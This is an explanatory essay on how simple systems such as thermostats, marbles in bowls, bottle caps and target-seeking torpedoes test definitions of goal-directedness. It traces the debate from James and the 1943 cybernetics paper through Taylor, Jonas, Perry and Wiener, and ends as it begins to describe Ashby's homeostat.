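# Thermostats, bottle caps and balls in basins as test cases for goal-directedness

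## How a simple case can test a definition of goal-directedness

A goal-directed system is one whose behaviour aims at some outcome. People are the standard example, most animals seem to qualify, and some machines may. What makes a system goal-directed is disputed. Philosophers have proposed definitions, as have the founders of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines) and, more recently, researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend. They have often tested these definitions on very simple objects, such as a homing torpedo, a thermostat, a marble in a bowl or a bottle cap.

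Many definitions of goal-directedness try to capture a pattern that William James called "the fixed end, the varying means". In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), he illustrated it by comparing living examples, which show the pattern, with nonliving ones, which do not. Iron filings sprinkled near a magnet fly to it, but if a card covers the poles, the filings press against the card forever and never travel round its edge. Romeo moves toward Juliet in as straight a line as the filings if nothing stands between them, but if there is a wall, he climbs it or finds some other way to her. Similarly, air bubbles rising through water lodge under an upturned jar, although a short trip down to the rim would free them, while a frog under the same jar searches until it finds the rim.

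James used this as a test for the presence of mind, and physiologists had already applied such a test. If acid irritates the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If that foot is amputated, the frog will often use the left one instead. Pflüger and Lewes argued that a mere mechanism would only have swung the stump through the air, just as pulling the trigger for an empty barrel of a double-barrelled gun does not fire the other barrel. James reported the argument without endorsing it. He also acknowledged that digestion and plant growth produce useful results, and that most people attribute these to automatic mechanism. Many later definitions keep the pattern of behaviour James described but do not require a mind.

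Those definitions split the pattern into two properties. Plasticity is reaching the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. Persistence is continuing toward an outcome by compensating for disturbances, within limits. This wording follows the philosopher Ernest Nagel, whose definitions Mark Bedau restates in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, trace both ideas to Nagel and to the earlier work of Gerd Sommerhoff, and illustrate them with a bacterium in water where food is diffusing. The bacterium shows plasticity because it tends toward the water with more food wherever it starts, and persistence because it gets back on course if a grain of sand blocks it for a moment.

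An experiment with rats shows how plastic an animal's route to a goal can be. The textbook chapter *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior* describes how D. A. Macfarlane trained rats to swim through a maze to food, then added a raised floor so that they had to wade. If the rats had learned only a chain of swimming movements, they would have had to relearn the maze, but after a single run they did as well wading as they had swimming.

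Neither property is all or nothing, and even the filings have both to some degree. A filing dropped anywhere within range ends up on the magnet, and it returns if nudged aside. The card stops it because getting around the card would require first moving away from the magnet, which Romeo and the frog can do. Much of the later debate is about whether this makes Romeo different in kind from a filing or only better at coping with obstacles.

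### Feedback, set points and basins

In negative feedback control, a gap between the present state and a reference state triggers action that reduces the gap. For example, someone who finds the shower too cold turns the tap toward hot, feels the result and adjusts again. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) tied purpose to this kind of control and distinguished it from positive feedback, in which the returning signal adds to the input without correcting anything.

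A set point is the reference value that a feedback device holds a quantity near. The temperature on a thermostat's dial is one.

A basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which a system ends up in the same final state or small set of states. The standard example, used in the Santa Fe Institute's *When is a basin of attraction like an octopus?* (2021), is a swinging pendulum. It comes to rest at its lowest point wherever it starts, so all its starting positions lie in one basin. An electricity grid has several basins, because it settles into normal operation from some starting states and into a blackout from others.

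A basin describes where a system ends up, and negative feedback is one way for it to get there. A pendulum settles at the bottom without any part measuring how far away the bob is, whereas a thermostat has a part that responds to the room's temperature and switches the heating on or off. People can agree on these facts and still disagree about whether the difference matters to having a goal.

### What a counterexample can do

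Suppose someone proposes that a system is goal-directed whenever it behaves plastically and persistently with respect to some state. A marble in a bowl fits. Release it anywhere on the inside of the bowl and it settles at the bottom; push it and it comes back. Yet most people would say that it has no goal. Three statements now conflict:

1. Whatever behaves plastically and persistently with respect to some state is goal-directed.
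2. The marble in the bowl behaves that way.
3. The marble in the bowl is not goal-directed.

These claims cannot all be true, and there are four ways to respond. One is to drop the definition, as Bedau eventually does. He stops trying to distinguish goal-directed systems by how they behave and instead asks whether their behaviour is good for anything.

A defender can instead amend the definition by adding a condition that the marble fails. Bedau tries six such conditions on behalf of the theory. For three of them, he describes a more elaborate pendulum that meets the new condition but still seems to have no goal. An amendment can also exclude too much. One of the six would rule out the kidneys and muscles that together keep the water content of a mammal's blood steady, a case the theory's defenders want to count as goal-directed.

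Another option is to accept the verdict and deny the third statement. *Defining optimization*, a research wiki page on the mathematical theory of agents, does this for optimization. It accepts that any system that settles into an attractor (the state or states at the bottom of a basin) is an optimizer. As Nagel pointed out about goals, a word that applies to nearly every process no longer distinguishes anything. The page responds by distinguishing a narrower class of optimizers, which it calls agents.

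The remaining response is to redraw the boundary of the object, which puts the second statement in question. A thermostat on a shop shelf doesn't regulate anything. When it is wired to a furnace in a house, the thermostat, the furnace and the air in the room form a loop that holds the temperature steady, so perhaps the goal belongs to the whole loop. Redrawing the boundary can reveal where a property resides, but it can also change the subject, because it leaves open whether the thermostat itself has a goal.

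A counterexample can also be something that plainly has a goal but that the definition excludes. Okasha (2022) observes in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that people often pursue a goal for a while, meet a difficulty and give up. Their behavior is not very persistent, but nobody concludes that they had no goal. Counterexamples of either kind work only against a definition. Babcock and McShea treat plasticity and persistence as typical signs of goal-directedness and decline to define it by them. Someone with that view can accept that a marble shows both signs and then ask what else is true of it.

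Okasha points out that Nagel, like the biologist Ernst Mayr, assumed he knew which things are goal-directed, apart from a few problem cases, and tested definitions against those judgments. Okasha doubts that the judgments are so reliable. "Goal-directed" is not a technical term in most of biology. The things theorists call goal-directed, from the growth of an embryo to the writing of an article, work in very different ways. Psychologists have also found that from an early age people see purpose where there is none, a habit that philosophers may share. If Okasha is right, the third statement in the list is weaker evidence than an observation would be, and an odd verdict is a weaker objection to a definition than it seems.

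When a definition has a practical use, there is a stronger reason than intuition to care how it classifies simple cases. In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, Daniel Filan wants a definition that someone could apply to a computer program's source code, before running it, to tell whether the program is optimizing for something its makers did not choose. A definition that also counted bottle caps as optimizers would be poorly suited to that purpose.

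### Why such simple systems

Animals make difficult test cases because there is so much to find out about them. Okasha describes the hunting spider *Portia*, which makes detours around obstacles and loses sight of its prey on the way. These detours look like planning, and James's filings could not make them. Experiments showed that the spider follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of vision. Before those experiments, two people could have agreed on what a plan is and still disagreed about whether the spider was planning.

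The forces on a marble in a bowl are known, the marble has no inner workings to discover, and no further experiment would settle whether it has a goal. If two people disagree about whether it has one, they disagree about what having a goal means. This makes the marble a good borderline case, meaning a simple system that competent judges disagree about, or that a definition classifies in a way many people find wrong.

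Simple cases can also mislead, because a judge may deny that an object has a goal when it is only unnecessary to describe it as having one. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, wrote that ascribing beliefs and wants is most straightforward for machines of known structure, such as thermostats, but most useful for things whose structure we hardly know. We can predict where a marble will stop, for example, without crediting it with a goal. One reader of Filan's post argued that things stop seeming like agents once we understand them down to the physics, as with the bubbles in a pan of boiling water. The reply was that one can understand an algorithm that completely and still see that it optimizes. That seems right, so being easy to understand should not count against an object's being goal-directed.

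### What the cases are asked to decide

People use these objects to ask which goal a thing has, as well as whether it has one at all. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that change their depth over the day. According to Wright, the goal of the movement is to keep the light around them constant, and its function, the benefit it brings, is a steady supply of oxygen. (Okasha thinks that escaping predators is the likelier benefit.) Light and oxygen normally vary together, so watching the plankton in a lake would not reveal which of them the movement tracks, but an experimenter with a lamp could find out. The difficulty is worse when the goal does not exist, as when a salmon heads for a home stream that has dried up or, in the philosopher Israel Scheffler's example, a cat waits at a mousehole with no mouse in it.

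Alignment researchers more often ask about optimization, which is roughly pushing some quantity up or steering things into a narrow range of outcomes. Evan Hubinger called it "notoriously difficult to define" in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. He named a post by Alex Flint and the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance as rival attempts. Taking the intentional stance means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them. Researchers also have to ask whether a thing is an optimizer itself or was optimized by some other process. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it does so because a designer gave it a suitable shape.

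Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, a stag's antlers are for something, as Okasha notes, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is.

| Case | Source | Definition under test |
|---|---|---|
| Target-seeking torpedo | Rosenblueth and colleagues | Purpose as behaviour under negative feedback |
| Thermostat, as a regulator | Debate over self-correcting machines | Purpose as self-correction |
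| Marble in a bowl | Nagel, following Sommerhoff | Goal-directedness as plasticity and persistence |
| Cat at an empty mousehole | Scheffler | Goal-directedness as feedback from the goal |
| Thermostat, as a believer | McCarthy | Having beliefs as fitting a description in terms of beliefs |
| Bottle cap and liver | Filan, with the cap from Abram Demski | Optimization as raising a quantity above what it would be if the system were absent or random |
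| Ball in a basin | Flint | Optimization as moving from a broad basin of attraction to a small target set despite disturbances |

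## The target-seeking torpedo and the definition of purpose as feedback

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, came to the subject of purpose through the problem of shooting down aircraft. In September 1940 German bombers were attacking British cities, killing 448 civilians on 7 September alone (Galison 1994, *The Ontology of the Enemy*). That month Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, to volunteer. He spent the next few years on what he called the anti-aircraft predictor, a computing device meant to help gunners on the ground by working out where an enemy plane would be a few moments later (Najafi and Galison 2003, an interview also titled *The Ontology of the Enemy*).

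Gunners needed the predictor because a shell takes time to arrive, so they had to aim at where the plane would be. The predictor was not a success, but according to Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as negative feedback, with the distance between the exploding shells and the plane as the gap to close.

Wiener's engineering partner was Julian Bigelow. Their co-author Arturo Rosenblueth was a Mexican physiologist who had worked at Harvard with Walter Cannon on how the body regulates itself. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of the book *The Things We Do*, credits the three with being the first to clearly link the behaviour of animals to that of feedback machines.

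In a short 1943 paper, Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to make purpose respectable again. Teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, had a bad name, chiefly, they thought, because people assumed it needed a cause that came after its effect. Scientists had rightly dropped that idea, but they had dropped purpose along with it. Rosenblueth and colleagues put causality outside the scope of their essay and held only that purpose, as they defined it, does not depend on causality. *The Engineering of Purpose* goes further than they did when it presents their paper as explaining purpose by ordinary present causes that act in a circle, though that is a natural way to describe a feedback loop.

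### Classifying behaviour from the outside

The authors proposed to study an object through its outputs, the changes it produces in its surroundings, and its inputs, the outside events that change it. They called this the behaviouristic method. It leaves out the object's internal structure, which they assigned to a separate, "functional" kind of study, so they could describe a cat and a torpedo in the same terms. They did not think animals and machines were alike inside. They noted that a human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working side by side, while a television receiver builds its picture by scanning one point after another.

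They defined "behaviour" as any change in an object that someone could detect from outside. They saw that this was too broad to be useful by itself, so they sorted behaviour with a series of questions, each applied only to what passed the one before.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy of its output? | Active | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird |
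| Can an observer interpret the behaviour as directed at a goal? | Purposeful | Purposeless: a roulette wheel, a clock, a gun |
| Do signals from the goal modify the behaviour while it is going on? | Feedback, or "teleological" | Non-feedback: a snake's strike |
| Does the object extrapolate the path of its goal? | Predictive: a cat chasing a mouse | Non-predictive: an amoeba, a bloodhound on a trail |

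An active object may have taken in its energy earlier, but the input that triggers its behaviour does not power it. A thrown stone is passive because the throw supplies all its energy. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also classes a soaring bird as passive, since the bird controls energy that stays outside it, in the moving air. Only active behaviour can be purposeful in this scheme so, oddly, a vulture that soars for an hour looking for a carcass would have no purpose until it flapped its wings. One could reply that the muscles adjusting the wings are active, but then the classification depends on which part of the bird one is watching.

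They called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with some other object or event. They admitted that this was vague, and they defended the idea of purpose by pointing to voluntary movement. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses to bring it to the mouth, but does not choose which muscles will contract, how hard or in what order. They thought this explained why physiologists had learned so little about voluntary action by stimulating the brain's motor regions, since the stimulation sets off the outgoing nerve pathways but not a purpose.

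They then gave three counterexamples to the view that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to behave without purpose. A clock is useful and runs in an orderly way, but its movement does not head for any final condition, so neither usefulness nor order is enough to make a machine purposeful. A gun can hit a target, but it can also fire at random, so reaching a goal is not part of how the gun itself works. By contrast, they called a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful". Unlike a shot from a gun, the torpedo changes course if the target moves after firing.

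The torpedo steers by negative feedback, in which its margin of error controls what it does next. A snake's strike at a frog is also purposeful but does not use negative feedback, because it is so fast that nerve impulses probably could not travel from the snake's eye to its brain and on to its muscles in time to correct the movement.

Feedback can also go wrong. A machine chasing a moving light may overshoot when the light turns. It then receives a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots on the other side, and swings more and more widely until it misses the light altogether. The authors saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. Such a patient shows no obvious trouble at rest, but when lifting a glass of water to the mouth, makes larger and larger swings as the glass gets close, and spills the water. The authors suggested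 that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The paper's other examples show where a label applies, but this one uses an engineering fault to form a hypothesis that physiologists could test.

The last division concerns prediction. An amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to, while a cat runs toward where the mouse is going to be. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls the cat's behaviour first-order prediction because it involves only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, since the thrower must also foresee the stone's path. Wiener had faced much the same problem with shells and aircraft. Shooting with a sling or a bow is of a higher order still. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because a smell indicates only distance. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow guessed that the nervous system of a rat or a dog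 could not manage the third or fourth order, and that this might be part of what separates humans from other mammals.

They conceded that each division in their scheme picks out one feature that someone finds interesting and leaves everything else undifferentiated, and that other schemes would work as well for other ends. This answers the complaint that their classes are arbitrary, but it does not settle whether they were entitled to the word "purpose", which people had been using long before 1943.

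### Two tensions in the definition

The authors defined purposeful behaviour by how an observer may interpret it. But they also called some machines intrinsically purposeful, and wrote that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact, not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. These claims are in tension. If interpretation is enough, the authors could not object to someone interpreting a clock as trying to reach noon. If purpose is intrinsic, interpretation is only a way of finding it, and the definition should specify what the observer finds.

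The best repair to the definition is to read "may be interpreted" as "an observer would be right to interpret", and to say that feedback is what makes the observer right. An experimenter can test for feedback without breaking the rule against looking inside the torpedo, by moving the target or muffling its noise and recording whether the torpedo changes course. The behaviouristic method allows this test because it examines only how output depends on input.

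The other tension concerns feedback. The authors wrote that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", yet they divided purposeful behaviour into a class with feedback and a class without it. Their explanation of the division suggests a way to resolve this. They said that signals must come from the goal at some time, but that in non-feedback behaviour none of these signals changes what the object does while it is acting. The snake saw the frog before striking, so on this reading the hunt as a whole involves signals from the goal and only the strike lacks them.

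This solution is incomplete because looking first and then striking is different from correcting an error, and "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines feedback as control by error. The paper also gives a second example of behaviour without feedback, a machine that someone has set to run into a luminous object although the machine cannot sense light. No signal from the light ever reaches this machine, and only the person who aimed it could see where the light was. The same is true of a gun, yet the paper denies that a gun's behaviour is purposeful. Its criteria do not distinguish a gun aimed at a lamp from a blind machine set to collide with one.

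Near the end of the paper, the authors adopted a narrower definition that avoids most of this trouble. They reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful reactions controlled by their own error, which makes it a synonym for control by negative feedback. The torpedo and the cat qualify, while the snake's strike and the blind machine do not. The definition still requires some interpretation, because they measured the error from "the final state interpreted as the purpose", and someone has to decide which state that is.

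### The thermostat, the ball and the bottle cap by the 1943 criteria

The 1943 paper's criteria determine whether a thermostat, a ball in a basin or a bottle cap is goal-directed, though the paper mentions none of them.

The ball is classed as passive because whoever lifts or pushes it supplies the energy, so it fails the first test and the question of a goal does not arise. This classification may be wrong, because a ball perched on the rim has stored the energy of being lifted, and the light tap that sets it rolling does not power the roll. That is close to the paper's description of an active object. One can answer, correctly, that the stored energy belongs to the ball and the Earth together, but that larger system would then count as active. Much depends on the energy test, because the later tests exclude the ball less clearly. Near the bottom of the basin, the force that brings the ball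 back grows with its distance from the lowest point, which looks a good deal like control by a margin of error.

A bottle cap is passive too, because it keeps the water in by its shape and spends no energy doing so. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) pointed out that under the 1943 definition even a perfectly static object behaves if the things around it are moving. So a cap on a bottle of sloshing water behaves, though only passively.

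The thermostat's class depends on whether the furnace counts as part of it. In a simple thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch. The energy that bends the strip comes from the room, and the energy that warms the house comes from the furnace, so the thermostat alone is passive, like the soaring bird. If the furnace is included, the system burns its own fuel and the difference between the actual temperature and the set point controls it, so it is active, purposeful and non-predictive, in the same class as the amoeba.

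Some of the language in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" fits the thermostat badly. The paper refers to "signals from the goal", and a ship does make noise that a torpedo can pick up. But a temperature of 20 degrees that the room has not yet reached sends no signals. The thermostat responds to the actual temperature, which it compares with the setting on the dial. With the torpedo, it is easy to confuse the source of the signals with the condition that counts as success, because both involve the ship. The thermostat shows that they are different, and the confusion mattered in the later debate.

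### Taylor's objections and the reply

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, examined the paper seven years after it appeared. By then Wiener's book *Cybernetics* (1948) had made the subject famous. In it, Wiener described the paper as setting out a program for a large body of experimental work. Taylor thought the paper deserved a closer look.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener wrote that Richard Taylor objected to their criteria for purpose, their definition of behaviour, their use of the word "correlation", their contrast between the vague and the general, and their statement that a system may reach a final condition. They complained that there was "little, if anything, in our paper to which he does not emphatically object".

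Some of these objections do little to weaken the argument. The definition of behaviour is very broad, but the authors said so in 1943 and introduced their classification for that reason. They left "correlation" undefined. Taylor took them to mean only that two things are related to each other in some way, and he allowed that a more precise sense would not change their argument.

His most serious objection was that it is hard to say what an inanimate object's goal is without tacitly bringing in people's purposes. A torpedo reaches a ship, but it also explodes, makes a loud noise and sinks to the seabed in pieces. Perhaps we pick out reaching the ship as its goal only because we know what navies want. If any condition in which a process ends could be its goal, nearly every process would have one.

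Rózsahegyi (1969), in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, a study in Hungarian of the cybernetic idea of an "inner goal", reconstructs the answer that Rosenblueth and Wiener could give. A goal has to be tied to the way the object works. If a wall clock stops at eleven, that is its final condition, but its earlier running did not depend on it, and one could understand the clock without mentioning it. In a target-seeking machine, by contrast, a sensor keeps comparing what the machine has done with the required result, and the difference changes what the machine does next. The way the machine works therefore distinguishes one condition from all the others it might end in.

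Rosenblueth and Wiener also held that the designer's purposes are irrelevant. According to Rózsahegyi, they said that the goal of a sound-seeking torpedo is the source of the sound, and the goal of a mechanical dog chasing a rabbit is the rabbit. This position is consistent, but some people will find its consequences strange. If a torpedo turned back and homed in on the submarine that had fired it, the crew would say it had gone wrong. On Rosenblueth and Wiener's view, it would be pursuing its goal just as well as before, because the submarine's engines are also a source of sound.

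To emphasise the similarity between people and machines, they described a car following a man along a road in order to run him down. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes them asking what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver. It would make no immediate difference to the man, who should jump out of the way in either case.

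The example of the driverless car is effective against anyone who thinks that only a living thing could behave that way. It is weaker against Taylor, because Rosenblueth and Wiener described the car from the start as having "the clear purpose" of running the man down, and whether the driverless car has a purpose is the point in dispute. The two cars might also behave differently under further tests. A human driver may brake if someone shouts that this is the wrong man. Rosenblueth and Wiener could reply that an engineer might build a machine that also responded to such a message, which would remove the difference. But that would only make the two cars' behaviour more alike, without showing that having a purpose is just a matter of behaviour.

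Their examples also left it unclear what kind of thing a goal is. In 1943 they treated it as a final condition, but in 1950 as a sound source or a rabbit. Israel Scheffler, whose argument Rózsahegyi sets out, noticed that the definition requires the goal to send signals during the behaviour, which a final condition cannot do because it does not yet exist. The goal would therefore have to be the object the machine is tracking, which creates another difficulty when no such object exists.

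Rózsahegyi argues that the goal is a relation between the machine and the object, not the object or the final condition alone. The machine's structure determines which relation it is, as the power steering of a ship shows. When a helmsman or an automatic sensor detects that the ship has strayed from its route, he or it turns the wheel. One voltage represents the position of the wheel and another the position of the rudder, and a motor turns the rudder according to the difference between them. An engineer could build the same equipment to steer the ship away from the route, and the signals coming from the route would be exactly the same. Rosenblueth and Wiener had also remarked that a light-sensitive machine might seek light or avoid it. Rózsahegyi's account clears up the ambiguity and fits the wording of 1943 better than the examples of 1950 do.

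Rózsahegyi thinks the purpose of a target-seeking torpedo still depends on its designers. A hunting rifle has a purpose only as part of what the hunter is doing, since the animal has no effect on how the rifle works. The torpedo's target does affect how the torpedo works, and Rózsahegyi grants that it makes sense to speak of the torpedo's inner goal. But explaining why the torpedo has that goal and not another requires mentioning the people who built it, because the goal first existed as an idea in their minds.

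That is true of torpedoes, but it concerns how they came to have their structure. Two torpedoes with the same structure would track the same sound whatever their histories, so Rosenblueth and Wiener can keep their claim about what each one's goal is. They have more trouble explaining the word "error". An experimenter observing the machine from outside can measure the difference between two quantities and see that the machine reduces it. But calling the difference an error implies that one of the quantities is how things ought to be, which the experimenter cannot establish by measurement.

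### Belief, desire and need

Taylor published a rejoinder the same year. He accepted that his opponents had clarified their view and removed some of the difficulties. They had also objected that he had never said what he took purpose to be. He thought this was fair but denied that the omission weakened his criticisms. He then proposed that a thing behaves purposively when it desires some future object, event or state of affairs, believes that behaving in a certain way will help bring it about, and behaves in that way. He credited the suggestion to an earlier paper by the philosopher C. J. Ducasse. He also said the cybernetic thesis was hardly new, since R. B. Perry had defended virtually the same one in 1917, with the thermostat among his examples.

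The account makes goals easy to identify. Of all the things that happen when someone acts, the goal is the one the person wanted. Taylor observed that people usually know what they want without watching what they do. He could have cited his opponents in support, since they had written in 1943 that the concept of purpose is based on our awareness of voluntary activity, an awareness that is not available to an observer who records only inputs and outputs.

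The weak point in Taylor's account is how little it requires of a belief. He allowed beliefs and desires to be tacit because he did not want to say that people act purposively only when they have thought things through. If a chair collapses under a man, we may say that he believed it would hold him even if he had never thought about the chair. But our evidence for this belief is mostly that he sat down, which is a fact about his behaviour. If sitting down is enough to show a tacit belief about a chair, a defender of the torpedo can ask why steering toward a noise is not enough to show a tacit belief about where the noise is. Taylor could answer that the man has many other beliefs and could put this one into words if asked. This is reasonable, but it adds requirements that his account did not contain, and a dog could not meet the one about words.

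Neither side won outright. Rosenblueth and Wiener dealt with the complaints about their terms and had a good reply to the claim that any final condition would serve as a goal, but they did not show that being controlled by feedback is the same as having a purpose. Taylor assumed that the two are different, and he gave no independent reason why a machine could not have beliefs and desires of the thin kind he allowed.

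The philosopher Hans Jonas raised a different objection to cybernetics in a 1952 essay. He began with a torpedo steered by a human pilot. The purpose clearly belongs to the pilot, and the torpedo is an instrument for carrying it out. He then replaced the pilot with a regulator that links the torpedo's sensors to its steering. Jonas argued that the regulator is one more mechanical part with no purpose of its own, and he saw no reason to think that the purpose had passed to the torpedo as a whole. The torpedo still serves a person's purpose, though that person is more distant from it than the pilot was.

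In Jonas's view, the torpedo has no needs. An animal has to keep taking in food and energy or it will die, so what happens to it matters to it, and it acts because of what it needs or cares about. Feedback may be necessary for this but cannot be sufficient, since a feedback loop can work in something to which nothing matters.

This identifies a real difference between torpedoes and animals, one that no improvement in the torpedo's steering would remove. It is less clear that the difference is one of goal-directedness. People pursue many things that they do not need, such as winning at chess, and Jonas has to trace these back to some wider concern of a living being. The argument about replacing the pilot also assumes that the torpedo could have a purpose only by taking over the pilot's, which Rosenblueth and Wiener never claimed. They said that the torpedo has its own goal, the source of the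 sound, and that this may differ from what its makers wanted. Jonas and Taylor both exclude the torpedo, but they would probably disagree about a bacterium, which has to feed itself to stay alive and which few people would credit with beliefs.

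## The thermostat as a self-correcting machine

In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry asked whether a house with a thermostat acts for a purpose. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defined purpose by feedback twenty-six years later, and Taylor cited Perry's paper to show that their thesis was not new. Perry described the mechanism clearly and saw how closely it resembles what organisms do. But he declined to call it purpose in the strict sense, so Taylor overstated how much the two views had in common.

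Perry began with processes that end in a noticeable state. A moving body slows and stops, cooling water freezes, and by the second law of thermodynamics the energy of the universe spreads out until it can do no more work. People say these things "tend" toward their end states. Perry replied that an end state stands out only because it looks different from what came before or matters to us. It does no more to cause the earlier steps than any state along the way. To show that an event happens for the sake of a later state, one would have to show that it happens because it leads to that state rather than to another.

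He then distinguished a tendency to reach equilibrium from a tendency to maintain it. An ordinary clock reaches equilibrium when its spring runs down. A self-winding clock maintains something, because a second mechanism restores the tension whenever the spring loses it. Perry wrote this second kind of process as a sum. A system begins in state O, the environment changes it by E, the system responds with R, and the outcome is O again:

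O + E − R = O

This applies only if the environment varies independently of the system and the system has its own reserve of energy, which the disturbance releases but does not supply. In one of Perry's examples, a particle in the larynx sets off a cough that removes it, but the particle does not supply the energy for the cough.

### The candle flame

Perry said that a candle flame does not qualify, although it seems to fit the formula because it keeps its shape while its material constantly changes, and straightens after a gust of wind bends it. His reason was that the flame does nothing to counteract the gust. It stays bent as long as the wind blows, and when the wind drops, the causes that gave the flame its shape operate as before. Perry said the same of whirlpools and waterfalls.

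A thermostat corrects for a disturbance while it lasts. If a cold wind blows all night, the furnace burns more fuel all night and the room stays near the set point. Perry counted both the thermostat and the governor that regulates a steam engine's speed as genuine cases of what he called compensatory adjustment. He added that their human design makes no difference, since similar mechanisms might have arisen in nature.

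The contrast is a good one, though less sharp than Perry made it. A flame in a steady wind leans only to the angle at which the push of the wind balances the rise of the hot gas. A thermostat does not hold a room at exactly the set point, and some thermostats obey the same equation as a ball settling in a bowl. The flame even has a reserve of energy in its wax, but a gust does not set off an additional response in the flame that works against the gust.

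### Why Perry withheld the word "purpose"

Perry did not think it nonsense to call the thermostat's set temperature good and an open window bad. He cared more about keeping the principles distinct than about labelling them. But he wanted to reserve "purpose" for something narrower, which he had provisionally defined in an earlier paper as acting in a certain way because the action agrees with what the agent expects.

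He argued that the thermostat responds because of the stimulus and not because of the result. The environment varies, the response varies with it according to a fixed rule, and the result stays constant. Anyone who knows the rule and the stimulus can work out the response. The response would occur because of its result only if it occurred when it led to a certain outcome and not otherwise.

Perry held animals to the same standard. A bird that flies south in autumn avoids the winter before it arrives, which no ordinary thermostat could do. But Perry thought that if natural selection has given the bird a fixed series of responses to the regular cycle of seasons, its migration is as automatic as a cough.

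One could object that a thermostat does respond to its results, since the room's temperature at nine o'clock depends partly on how much the furnace ran at half past eight. The neuroscientist Henry Yin makes a more general version of this objection in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* (2013). He argues that stimulus-response accounts leave out how a feedback system's output continuously affects its input.

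Yin is right about feedback, since each burst of heating depends on the temperature that earlier heating produced. But the rule "heat when the room is cold" does not depend on whether following it has ever warmed the room. If an electrician crosses the wires so that the furnace burns when the room is too warm, the thermostat will keep following the new rule while the room overheats. Perry's argument relies only on the point about the rule, so Yin's objection does not refute it.

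### Wiener's thermostat and a heated house

In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener introduced the thermostat after describing a railway signalman, who pulls levers to move signals and switches. Because a switch may have frozen or snow may have bent a signal arm, each one sends its actual position back to the signal tower. Wiener called this a chain of feedback with a human link. His first example of a chain with no human link was the house thermostat, followed by the steam-engine governor. Both became stock examples, and Asaro still uses them to explain negative feedback in *An historical essay on cybernetics*.

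*Cybernetics* made the thermostat famous but did not argue at length that thermostats have purposes. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, another chapter of *The Things We Do*, points out that the only entry for "purpose" in the index of *Cybernetics* is "purpose tremor", the cerebellar disorder that the 1943 paper had discussed.

Suppose a house loses 200 watts of heat for each degree it is warmer than the air outside. A thermostat holds the rooms at 20°C by switching an 8,000-watt furnace on and off. When it is 0°C outside, the house needs 20 × 200 = 4,000 watts, so the furnace runs half the time. At −10°C, the house needs 6,000 watts and the furnace runs three-quarters of the time. The last column of the table gives the temperature in the same house with no thermostat and a heater that always produces 4,000 watts.

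| Outside | Heat needed for 20°C | Furnace runs | Room with thermostat | Room with constant 4 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 2 kW | 25% of the time | 20°C | 30°C |
| 0°C | 4 kW | 50% | 20°C | 20°C |
| −10°C | 6 kW | 75% | 20°C | 10°C |
| −20°C | 8 kW | 100% | 20°C | 0°C |
| −25°C | 9 kW | 100% | 15°C | −5°C |

The house with the constant heater behaves like Perry's candle flame. After a cold spell at −10°C, the house returns to 20°C only once the outside temperature is back to 0°C.

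Below −20°C the thermostat fails too. The furnace is running all the time and can keep the house only 40 degrees warmer than the air outside, so each further degree of cold lowers the room temperature by a degree. If an open window raises the heat loss to 300 watts per degree, the thermostat fails at about −7°C. Perry allowed for this limit when he called such a building adapted to its environment provided that the heating plant can cope with the usual changes in temperature.

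A thermostat can also fail when the furnace is powerful enough to heat the house. Wiener warned that a badly designed one can make a house's temperature oscillate violently, and compared this to the swinging hand of a patient with purpose tremor. When it is 0°C outside, a furnace that never switched off would heat the house to 40°C, and one that never switched on would let it cool to 0°C. If the thermostat responds late, the room overshoots the 20°C setting in one direction and then the other.

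Wiener worked out mathematically when such swings die away. His simplest case is a device whose correction arrives after a fixed delay. Suppose each degree of error brings a late correction that leaves the device 0.8 of a degree off in the opposite direction. The errors are then 1, −0.8, 0.64 and so on, soon becoming negligible. If the figure is 1.2, the errors are 1, −1.2, 1.44, and they keep growing. The swings die away only if the figure is below 1, so a correction in the right direction can still make the error grow if it is too strong for its delay.

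### A machine that changes its own rule

A thermostat with crossed wires never corrects its wiring. In the 1940s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that could recover from a fault of this kind. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat*, when an experimenter pushed a critical variable away from its proper values, the machine changed its own structure in steps until it found a way of behaving that kept the variable within limits.

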